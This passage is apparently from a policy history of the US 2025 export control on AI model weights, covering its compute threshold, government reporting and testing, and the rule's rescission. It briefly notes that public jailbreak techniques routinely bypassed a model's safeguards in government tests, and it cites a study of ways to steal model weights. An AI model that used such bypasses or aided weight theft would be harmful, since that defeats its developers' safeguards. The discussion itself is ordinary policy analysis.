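| Value of M (invented) | Threshold for a closed model trained from scratch | Training a company could add to an open model |
|---|---|---|
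| 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.25 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

When M is 4 × 10^25, a quarter of it is only 10^25, so the fixed allowance of 2 × 10^25 applies. Suppose the best open model also took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. A company that adds 3 × 10^25 exceeds the allowance but needs no licence, because its total of 7 × 10^25 is still below 10^26. If it adds 7 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and it does need a licence. Note 1 doesn't change the result in either case.

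Now suppose M is 9 × 10^25 and the open model took that many operations to train. If a company adds 2.2 × 10^25, the total is 1.12 × 10^26, which is over the general threshold, but Note 1 exempts the company because it added less than a quarter of M (2.25 × 10^25). A competitor that trains a closed model from scratch with the same total needs a licence. If the first company adds 3 × 10^25 instead, it needs one too.

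When M rises to 2 × 10^26, both limits rise with it. The competitor's model is exempt because training it took less computation than matching the best open model would. A company that starts from an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can train it with up to 5 × 10^25 more and export the result freely, even though the result may well be better than any model available to download.

BIS published two figures for the fixed allowance, 2 × 10^25 in the preamble and 2.5 × 10^25 in the control list entry, which is the part with legal force. With the second figure, the two amounts are equal when M is 10^26, and the allowance in the first two rows of the table becomes 2.5 × 10^25. WilmerHale's summary gave a third version, 10^25 operations or 10 per cent. The firm may have been working from an earlier text, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had posted an advance copy online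 with a warning that the *Federal Register* version would prevail. The *Federal Register* lists no correction to the rule by BIS. The difference would have mattered only to a few companies, which would have had to decide which number to follow.

Because the threshold depended on the best open model in the world, a developer in any country could have moved it without the agreement of anyone in Washington except the officials who estimated M. For example, if five closed American models had been trained with 1.2, 1.8, 3, 5 and 9 × 10^26 operations, the control would have covered all five while M was below 10^26. If a laboratory in China or France had then published an open model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the control would have covered only the largest three. An open model that would take 6 × 10^26 operations to match would have left only the largest covered.

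The possibility was realistic. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the release of open weights as part of China's policy of spreading its AI abroad, with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 as examples. It adds that American chip controls may slow the training of such models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. BIS expected increasingly powerful models to come from foreign sources and thought it useless to control general-purpose models behind the frontier. On this view, the control's shrinking scope was a sensible part of the design. It also meant that the control could restrict American companies only while their closed models stayed ahead of all open models.

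However, a strong open model would not necessarily have raised the threshold. M depended on the most efficient published methods, so if a developer published an excellent model along with an efficient way to train it, M might have stayed below 10^26. The control would then have continued to cover large closed models that were no better than the open one. The control could also have missed more capable models. BIS believed that closed developers had proprietary methods that extracted more capability from the same computation. If M were 2 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations might have been exempt despite being considerably more capable than the best open model.

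### Where real models stood

In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it described models trained with that much compute as the next generation. WilmerHale understood this to mean that no existing model met the control's parameters. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as of July 2024.

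Developers of closed models rarely publish the numbers of weights and tokens that BIS's formula requires, so outsiders estimate the total from evidence such as the chips a company owns and how long it trained the model. The table uses estimates from the research institute Epoch AI for the two closed models, rounded because they are uncertain. The totals for the two open models come from applying the formula to figures that Meta and DeepSeek published. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so N is 37 billion.

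| Model | Developer and year | Weights at release | Estimated training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | Closed | 2 × 10^25 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Grok 3 | xAI, 2025 | Closed | 4 to 5 × 10^26 | 400–500% |

If the estimate for Grok 3 is roughly right, a model over the threshold appeared in February 2025, about a month after BIS issued the rule and well before companies had to comply. More would probably have followed quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Epoch AI's count of 30 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and a separate Epoch estimate that training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five per year. At that rate, training compute increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months. The threshold covered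 almost nothing in January 2025, but it could have covered most new frontier models by the end of 2026 unless open models had raised it.

A good open model might not have done so, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. It performed well for its time but was trained with about a thirtieth of the computation at the control's threshold, and DeepSeek publicly described its training methods. An official estimating M would have had little reason to think that matching the model required 10^26 operations.

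Kimi K3 is much harder to place relative to the threshold. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens and used all of its 2.8 trillion weights for each one, the formula gives 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If it used only a twentieth of its weights for each token, as a model built like DeepSeek-V3 might, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^25. Both cases rest on assumptions made for illustration, and their results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A company working out its obligations from public information would have faced the same uncertainty, and would still have had to convert the model's benchmark scores into a value for M.

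### The dispute over compute

Training compute measures an input to a model, so a control based on it will misclassify models that are more or less capable than their compute suggests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it "only a high-level proxy" for capability and warns that it is not a full assessment. The control list entry contained no test of what a model could do, so a video generator trained with 10^26 operations would have needed a licence even if it could not help anyone make a weapon.

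The compute proxy can also miss small models with dangerous specialist abilities. Executive Order 14110 set a second, much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that one model was already estimated to exceed it. BIS cited biological weapons as one reason for controlling weights, but adopted only the higher threshold.

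BIS defended compute as a "reasonable proxy" for capability, chosen with help from technical experts across the government. It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on the number of its weights, the size of its dataset and the amount of computation used in training. BIS said that more computation goes with better performance if the architecture stays the same. It also noted that developers set a compute budget before they start training. A company can therefore know in advance whether it will need a licence, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. BIS conceded that better measures of capability might become available and said it would consider them.

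There is a good case for using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends this use, and found that the executive order's reporting requirement used the 10^26 figure in this way. Under the weight control, crossing the same figure led to a worldwide licence requirement and, for most countries, a presumption of denial. If the threshold wrongly flagged a harmless model, the order would have required only some paperwork, but the control could have prevented the company from letting customers in most of the world run the model on their own machines. Officials could correct such errors through the licensing process, but only if a company was prepared to apply despite a likely refusal.

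The rise of reasoning models made training compute a less reliable proxy for capability. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they get better results by using more computation on each question. Caputo argues that governments had built their rules on the assumption that progress came mainly from ever larger pre-training, just as companies were turning to other methods. He relies partly on press reports that the latest large training runs had disappointed their developers, and acknowledges that others dispute this. But if reasoning can make a smaller model as capable as a larger one, the link between training compute and capability is weaker even if pre-training still works.

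BIS's count dealt with part of this problem because it included all training after the first stage, such as the training that teaches a model to reason. It did not include the computation that a model uses when it answers questions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have been exempt even if, given enough time to think, it outperformed a controlled model trained with 1.1 × 10^26. BIS did not discuss reasoning models in the part of the rule on weights, and it came closest to addressing this gap with its general promise to consider better measures.

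BIS addressed distillation much more specifically in its technical note about generated data, but the note also had weaknesses. Developers could have stayed below the 10 per cent limit, or published the generated data so that it no longer counted. The note could also have covered models that posed little risk. If a company used a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to produce most of the training data for a small model, the small model's count would have included all of those operations. It would then have needed a licence, however limited its abilities, unless M was high enough to exempt it.

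A foreign company that wanted to copy an American model's abilities could have bought the model's output through its API, which BIS had left open. If the company trained the copy on chips under American jurisdiction, the copy's weights might have counted as a 4E091 item, and the company would have needed a licence to send them to another country. But BIS would have had to learn where the training data came from, and the licence requirement would not have stopped the company from using the copy at home.

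The exemption for published weights left another gap. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have posted them online for everyone, including the Chinese armed forces. BIS accepted this risk for the time being. It judged that open models were less powerful than the best closed ones and did more good than harm, because small companies could build products with them and independent researchers could study their safety. It also promised to keep watching for signs that this had changed. In practice the control depended on companies' commercial interest in keeping their best models private.

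Allies faced very different burdens depending on whether they were on the list. Companies from the 18 listed countries and territories could mostly rely on the exception, though they had to meet its security conditions and accept American jurisdiction over large models they trained at home. Companies in the other 17 members of the European Union faced the same presumption of denial as companies in countries not allied with the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated objections, saying that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when the recipient was trustworthy and the destination was an ally with strong export controls.

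An unlisted country could receive up to twice its normal chip allocation if its government gave Washington suitable security assurances. BIS made no similar offer for weights. A Polish company that wanted to run an American model above the threshold on its own servers would have had to apply for a licence and overcome the presumption of denial, or use the model through the developer's API.

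## What officials had been told before the weight control, and what the rule cited

The threshold of 10^26 operations was more than a year old when BIS used it for the weight control. President Biden had used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to determine which AI developers had to report to the government. BIS collected those reports, so it had access to confidential information about companies whose models it was about to control, but BIS cited none of that information in the rule.

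### What developers had to report

In the order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess the industries behind national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Until the department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

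Developers had to describe the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, developers had to report the results of any they had run on four subjects: whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop or use, whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself.

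Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cut-off was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, at which a cluster could in principle complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips working at 16-bit precision. In September 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that number of chips for its new cluster in Memphis.

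Biden also told the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. These rules were the only part of the reporting scheme aimed at foreign developers, and they would have covered only those who rented computing power from American companies.

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It gave this date in its proposal for a permanent system later that year (Federal Register, 2024) but did not publish the number of replies or the companies' names.

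By the order's first anniversary, companies had notified the government of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The same sentence appears in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), so the two documents count as one piece of evidence. It shows that more than one company had reported, but not how many. BIS estimated in September 2024 that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, but this was a forecast of how many would have to report under the new proposal.

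The claim about red-team results is a little puzzling, because BIS also wrote in the proposal that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Companies may have reported tests of smaller models anyway, or early tests of larger models they had not yet released. If the tests covered only smaller models, officials would have had to extrapolate from them, without direct evidence about models above 10^26 operations, the kind they were about to control.

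### The proposal for quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January survey a pilot when it announced its proposal in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies would have had to email BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the limit, that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

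A company planning in April to start a large training run in September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April and, if it received BIS's questions on 1 May, answer them by 31 May. Officials would have known about the run and its security arrangements three months before it began, but they would have had no test results until there was a model to test. BIS expected the answers to take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, each would have spent about 330 hours, or two months' work for one person.

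BIS justified the reports by citing the defence industry's needs. It wanted to know whether American companies were building models that military suppliers could use, and how reliable and secure those models were. It also wanted to prepare in case adversaries used such models to develop weapons, and to judge whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft. It did not mention a plan to control exports of weights, though information about theft and weapons would have been useful for one.

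BIS proposed changing the definition of a reportable cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring all the machines to be in one data centre. It left the threshold for models at 10^26. Biden had set that figure before any company reported under the order, so officials cannot have derived the number in the weight control from the reports, though the reports may have given them a reason to keep it.

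BIS had not issued a final version of the reporting rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that he did so in an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The weight control had taken effect a week earlier, so the revocation did not affect what officials knew when they wrote the control. But it removed the instruction to collect reports almost four months before companies had to comply. To find out which models exceeded the threshold, BIS would have had to rely largely on companies that asked it to classify a model or applied for a licence.

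### The testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute could test some models itself. On 29 August 2024, it announced agreements with two companies that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *The Biden Administration Touts Its Big Year in AI*. The Department of Commerce announced that the institute had completed its first test of an unreleased model by the end of October.

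The institute and its British counterpart published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. One of the American tests used 40 public cybersecurity challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a flaw in a system. Claude solved 13 of them and o1 solved 18, while the best of the other models used for comparison solved 14. The testers worked to a short deadline and described their findings as preliminary.

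These results show fairly steady improvement in a skill that matters for cyberattacks. They do not show that a novice could use either model to carry out a serious attack, and it would be hard to use them to justify a worldwide licence requirement. The testers also reported that publicly known techniques routinely bypassed Claude's built-in safeguards. BIS argued in the weight control that someone who holds the weights can remove safeguards more easily, but this result suggested that users could often bypass them without the weights.

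Officials had access to more than these summaries. Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 directed the institute to work with the intelligence agencies on testing. The following month, Anthropic disclosed that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had been checking since April whether Anthropic's models could reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. The findings were not made public, so the government had at least one secret channel for learning about a model's dangerous knowledge.

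The testing agreements did not depend on the order that Trump revoked. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests* that OpenAI and Anthropic kept working voluntarily with the institute's successor, CAISI, and that the Trump administration later extended the programme to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

### The sources that BIS named

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the AI diffusion rule as the result of a year of consultation with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. The consultation must have begun at about the time the survey went out to developers. In the preamble, BIS did not cite the survey, any developer's report or any test of a model. It mentioned Executive Order 14110 only for the order's definition of model weights. The table lists the main evidence and policy statements that BIS did use.

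| Source | Date | What BIS used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community's annual threat assessment | 5 February 2024 | AI could help with military operations, cyberattacks and surveillance, and make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop |
| Homeland Security report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 26 April 2024 | AI may make such weapons easier to develop, for states and for others |
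| NTIA report on open weights | 30 July 2024 | Leaving open models uncontrolled while monitoring their risks |
| Biden's speech to the United Nations | 24 September 2024 | AI brings large benefits and large risks |
| National Security Memorandum on AI | 24 October 2024 | Misused AI could threaten national security and human rights |
| Research on training compute | No work named | Compute is a reasonable proxy for performance |
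| Technical experts across the government | No person or document named | The next generation of models will be significantly more dangerous |

The threat assessment appeared ten days after BIS sent out its survey, so the companies' answers are unlikely to have influenced it. The Homeland Security report is more likely to have drawn on private information, because Biden had told the department in Executive Order 14110 to consult AI laboratories, academics and outside testers when it studied these weapons. BIS may therefore have learned second-hand what developers knew. The NTIA report drew on hundreds of public comments, which anyone could read. The speech and memorandum are statements of policy that add little evidence.

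BIS did not identify the research on compute, but its description fits two well-known papers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that performance improved predictably with model size, data and training compute, and recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. BIS noted this disagreement. The two papers came mostly from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, so some of what officials believed about AI did come from its developers, but through public papers.

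The rule cites no company reports, but that proves very little about whether officials used them. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had promised companies this protection. Officials would probably have cited the same public documents whether they had relied heavily on the reports or had never opened them. BIS did not explain its evidence elsewhere either. The questions and answers in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) deal with matters such as chip allocations and security requirements.

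Some of BIS's statements about AI go further than the documents it cited, and these are a better place to look for signs of private information. If public evidence at the time supported a statement, there is no need to assume that officials had a confidential source for it.

### Whether the next generation would be more dangerous

BIS conceded that models below the threshold were already widely available and that some had "shown concerning capabilities". It justified the control by the risks it expected from future models, writing that technical experts across the government agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations "will significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security.

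This is a stronger claim than BIS's sources made. The intelligence agencies had described a potential danger, and the Homeland Security report had concluded that AI "may" lower the barriers. BIS cited no source for changing "may" to "will", or for its claim that experts agreed.

The published experiments did not justify such confidence either. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology. They worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat, some with the internet alone and others with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In September, OpenAI judged that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts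 to create one.

Anyone following this work could reasonably have expected better models to be more dangerous, but it was much harder to know that the danger would rise significantly at 10^26 operations. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 also came from training the model to reason at length, which weakens the link between capability and scale.

Officials may have had better evidence. In the 2023 order Biden gave the Energy Department until late July 2024 to build tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. He specified that the tools should be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", which is very close to what BIS claimed to know. The Energy Department also took part in the consultations on the rule. A classified forecast from that department would explain BIS's wording well, as would a developer's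 report on an unreleased model. But the experts could also have looked at the trend and agreed that it would continue. BIS's certainty is some, but not strong, evidence of private information, because agencies often write more confidently when they are defending a rule.

### Why closed models led

BIS assessed that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones because open developers had used less computing power and closed developers had "proprietary algorithmic advances" that got more capability out of the same computing power.

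Public benchmarks were enough to show that closed models were ahead. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The reason for this lead is harder to check, because an analyst needs to know how much compute went into a closed model to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and training method when it released the model in 2023.

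Outside estimates give BIS's explanation only limited support. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached roughly GPT-4's level more than a year later, using nearly twice as many training operations as OpenAI is thought to have used. OpenAI may have had better algorithms, but better data could also explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3 is evidence against BIS's explanation. DeepSeek released it on 26 December 2024, 18 days before the rule took effect, and it competed with leading closed models on many benchmarks using about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The closed developers may have had even better methods than the ones DeepSeek published, but the public could not know.

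Of BIS's statements about AI models, this one had the weakest public evidence and would have benefited most from company information. Biden's order asked developers about their training runs and test results but not their algorithms. Officials could have used the answers to estimate how much capability each company got from its computing power. They could also have heard about the algorithms in conversation. But they would have needed some way to check what they heard, because a company has good reason to tell the government that its secret methods put it ahead and are therefore worth protecting.

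### How closely companies held their weights

BIS wrote that the most advanced closed models were, in practice, "closely held by their developers". This matches almost exactly one of the subjects Biden's order required companies to report on, namely who possessed their weights and how they protected them. If any sentence about weights in the rule came from the survey, this one is a good candidate.

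But the statement is too general to require a confidential source. It was public knowledge that nobody could download the leading closed models. Their developers did use other companies' machines; Anthropic, for example, offered its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. BIS wrote in the same part of the rule that weights of models below the threshold were "already stored at locations across the globe", and these probably included the most advanced closed models of the time. Both statements can be true if a few companies controlled all the copies but kept them in many places. BIS would have needed the companies' help to count or locate the copies, and it published no such details.

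Closely held weights can still be stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways of stealing them, from bribing an employee to compromising the hardware. It divided attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states, and described the level of security needed against each. It concluded that developers would have to invest much more over several years to protect their weights against the strongest attackers.

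Model weights had also leaked after developers shared them with recipients they trusted. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on BitTorrent. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. These leaks are good public evidence for BIS's view that even a trusted recipient posed some risk, although nobody had publicly documented the theft of a leading closed model's weights.

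The study by Nevo and colleagues deals mostly with attackers who break in or recruit insiders. Export licences do not stop such attackers, who can target a data centre in Virginia as easily as one in Singapore. BIS attached security conditions to its licence exception, and some of these resemble the study's recommendations to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and restrict the interfaces that give access to them. However, a developer that kept its weights in the United States did not have to meet those conditions.

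### The forecasts of computing power

Companies had told the Commerce Department about their clusters and training plans, and the section of the rule closest to those reports is the one on chips. In it, BIS created an approval that let each data-centre operator accumulate a set amount of processing power in each country. Operators could apply unless their headquarters were in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS based the limits on what it called an extensive analysis of the clusters needed to train the largest models and of their likely growth. It set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it believed the most advanced models would need.

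Dividing the limits, which BIS stated in total processing performance (TPP), by the H100's score of 15,832 gives a rough equivalent in chips.

| Period | Limit per company and country (TPP) | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Because the limits trail the frontier by a year, the figure for early 2026 indicates that BIS thought a developer needed about 120,000 H100s in early 2025. xAI had publicly announced 100,000, so an analyst could have reached a similar estimate from the news. Company plans would have been more useful for the later figures, which imply that a leading developer would need some 320,000 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips, by 2026, but developers were announcing very large projects publicly too. The forecasts show that BIS wanted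 the kind of information the order produced, but not that BIS used it.

### What officials said about their own knowledge

In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, said he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a few years, quite possibly during Trump's term. He said the government was at a disadvantage because private companies had paid for advanced AI, so officials did not automatically understand it. They had understood earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons, space travel and the internet because the Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on them.

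Buchanan's account is more credible because he was admitting a weakness. But he was describing the government's general position, which the reporting duty was meant to improve. His remarks leave open whether a particular company's report influenced the weight control.

Officials had said similar things while the rule was in preparation. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, said in September 2024 that quarterly reports "would help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said publicly that the bureau was still developing a system to identify new frontier capabilities. Both were promoting a proposal and had reason to emphasise what they did not yet know. They also learned more in the following months, when the AI Safety Institute tested its first unreleased models. Even so, their statements suggest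 that four months before BIS issued the weight control, its leaders did not think they had a reliable view of what the most advanced models could do.

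## The withdrawal of the weight control, May 2025 to November 2026

BIS published the AI diffusion rule in the last week of Biden's presidency. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, so the incoming Trump administration had almost four months to decide what to do with the rule. The public could also comment until 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025).

### Objections to the rule

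Technology companies and their trade groups had begun attacking the rule before BIS issued it, and more objections followed on 13 January, when Biden's officials announced it. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Ned Finkle, a vice president of Nvidia, who complained that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs" and weaken American companies without improving security. Jason Oxman, who leads a technology trade group, thought the government had rushed the rule without properly consulting industry, and he asked the incoming administration to withdraw it.

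Cloud companies wanted to build data centres in countries where the rule capped the number of chips. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that the caps would make customers there doubt their supply of American technology and might send them to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission had immediately expressed concern that the rule restricted chip exports to some EU member states, and Mondaq reports considerable pushback from American allies.

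In April, seven Republican senators urged Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, to withdraw the rule before the compliance date. They warned of "irreversible damage to American innovation and competitiveness" (Senator Wicker's office, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). They also objected that the rule left Israel out of the top tier and would drive buyers to China's "unregulated cheap substitutes", according to Deccan Herald (2025).

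Hardly any of this concerned model weights, probably in part because the weight control cost companies little at the time. The law firm Steptoe estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and believed that no system had reached that number, although Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 suggests that one had. Nvidia, by contrast, stood to lose chip sales as soon as the rule applied.

Anthropic was an exception among the companies in wanting the government to keep the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), submitted on 29 April, the company called the framework essential to competing with China and recommended strengthening it. Its arguments were mainly about chips, particularly smuggling and China's access to computing power.

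### The announcement of May 2025

The main official statement is BIS's press release of 13 May, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said it was dropping the rule because the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with regulation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS had called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in an earlier statement, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) quotes.

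Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, and rejected what he called the Biden administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and later issue a replacement rule.

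BIS did not mention model weights or AI capabilities in the press release. Its diplomatic argument applied to the weight control as well as to the chip quotas, because a company from Poland or India seeking weights faced a presumption of denial. But BIS did not discuss whether the two parts of the rule deserved the same treatment. It also announced its decision two days before the comment period ended, so officials cannot have weighed the last of the 67 comments shown in the *Federal Register* record (BIS, 2025).

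### Guidance on training models for Chinese firms

BIS issued three documents with the announcement. In one it warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, and in another it advised them on keeping American chips from being diverted. The third, a policy statement (BIS, 2025), dealt with chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

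In the policy statement, BIS relied on "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows that it will serve a prohibited purpose. Here the prohibited purposes were weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS listed three activities that might need a licence if the people involved knew that the model would serve such a purpose:

- exporting advanced chips to a data-centre operator that will use them to train a model for one of these companies;
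- using chips already in a data centre for such training, which counts as a transfer;
- helping with the training, if the helper is a US person.

Suppose an American firm sells chips to a Malaysian data centre and knows that the data centre will use them to train a model for a Chinese retailer. Under the statement, that knowledge alone does not create a licence requirement. The firm would also have to know that the model was meant for weapons or military intelligence, though deliberately avoiding that knowledge would not exempt it. BIS added that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule.

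Jenner & Block considered the guidance largely a restatement of existing policy. It did not replace the weight control. Under the January rule, a company would have needed a licence or an exception to send a sufficiently large closed model abroad, whatever the recipient planned to do with it. The May statement concerned the chips and labour used in training, and applied only when somebody knew of a dangerous purpose. It would not have stopped an American developer from sending finished weights to an ordinary company in Brazil.

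In its one claim about capabilities, BIS said it had determined that access to advanced chips for training had "the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in the embargoed countries. It cited no model or test, and the claim closely resembles what BIS had been writing about AI since 2022.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against the control

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, five days after the rule appeared in the *Federal Register*. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Training V3 had taken about a thirtieth of the computation at the control's threshold, and the further training added little. Anyone could now download a model that rivalled one of the best closed models on some important tests, though it was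 trained with far less computation than BIS had chosen as a sign of danger.

R1 therefore gave officials a good argument against the weight control. It made the threshold of 10^26 operations look like a poor guide to what a model could do, and it reduced the benefit of keeping closed weights from foreign companies. The exemption for closed models no better than the best open one would not have helped much, because R1, like V3, had taken little computation to train.

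CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also argued that the rule encouraged second-tier countries to develop open models, because it covered weights trained on American-controlled chips unless the developer published them. It added that China could then use DeepSeek to present itself as the patron of open AI while the United States built "a walled garden".

Senior officials knew about R1, but it did not lead them to favour looser controls. On 27 January, after a steep fall in Nvidia's share price, Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. At his confirmation hearing two days later, Lutnick accused DeepSeek of getting around the chip controls and said this had to end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month that DeepSeek's progress made chip controls more important. People could read R1 as a reason to tighten controls or as proof that controls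 did not work, depending on which policy they already favoured.

The timing also counts against R1 as the main cause. Nvidia and the trade group had made their case a week before DeepSeek released R1, and the senators made much the same arguments in April. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, too early for it to have influenced him, so his administration evidently meant to undo Biden's AI policies regardless of DeepSeek.

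Officials may have had reasons that they did not give publicly. But if R1 had persuaded them that the weight control was pointless, they had little reason to hide it. DeepSeek had been front-page news for months, and they could respectably have dropped the rule by saying that China had made it obsolete. Instead they talked about regulation, diplomacy and Biden. Some of their supporters did the same. Two months later Mark Alford, a Republican congressman, thanked Lutnick for the decision in a letter, Alford (2025), that praised the cabinet for "unwinding Biden's bad policies". Alford also claimed that the rule would have helped China win the AI race.

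Commercial diplomacy probably mattered a great deal. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, starting a tour of Gulf states. These states wanted large numbers of American chips, but the rule had placed them in the second tier. The timing alone is weak evidence, but the Commerce Department later cited its Middle East agreements as a success of its export policy.

R1 may still have contributed by making Chinese competition feel closer, which strengthened the case for selling American technology quickly. This is an inference from the general mood in Washington. No public record shows that any official supported the weight control before R1 and opposed it afterwards, and the other reasons are enough to explain the decision.

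### Keeping the weight control without the quotas

The government could have dropped the chip quotas and kept the control on weights. Hardly anyone had complained about the weight control, and it did not threaten Nvidia's sales. Yet no prominent critic or supporter of the rule proposed this compromise. Anthropic wanted to keep the whole framework. In a letter to Lutnick on 30 April, members of the House asked him to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change its structure, and offered to help him devise something more targeted (Representative McCormick's office, 2025). One of the 67 public comments may have suggested keeping the weight control alone, but if so, nobody campaigned publicly for it.

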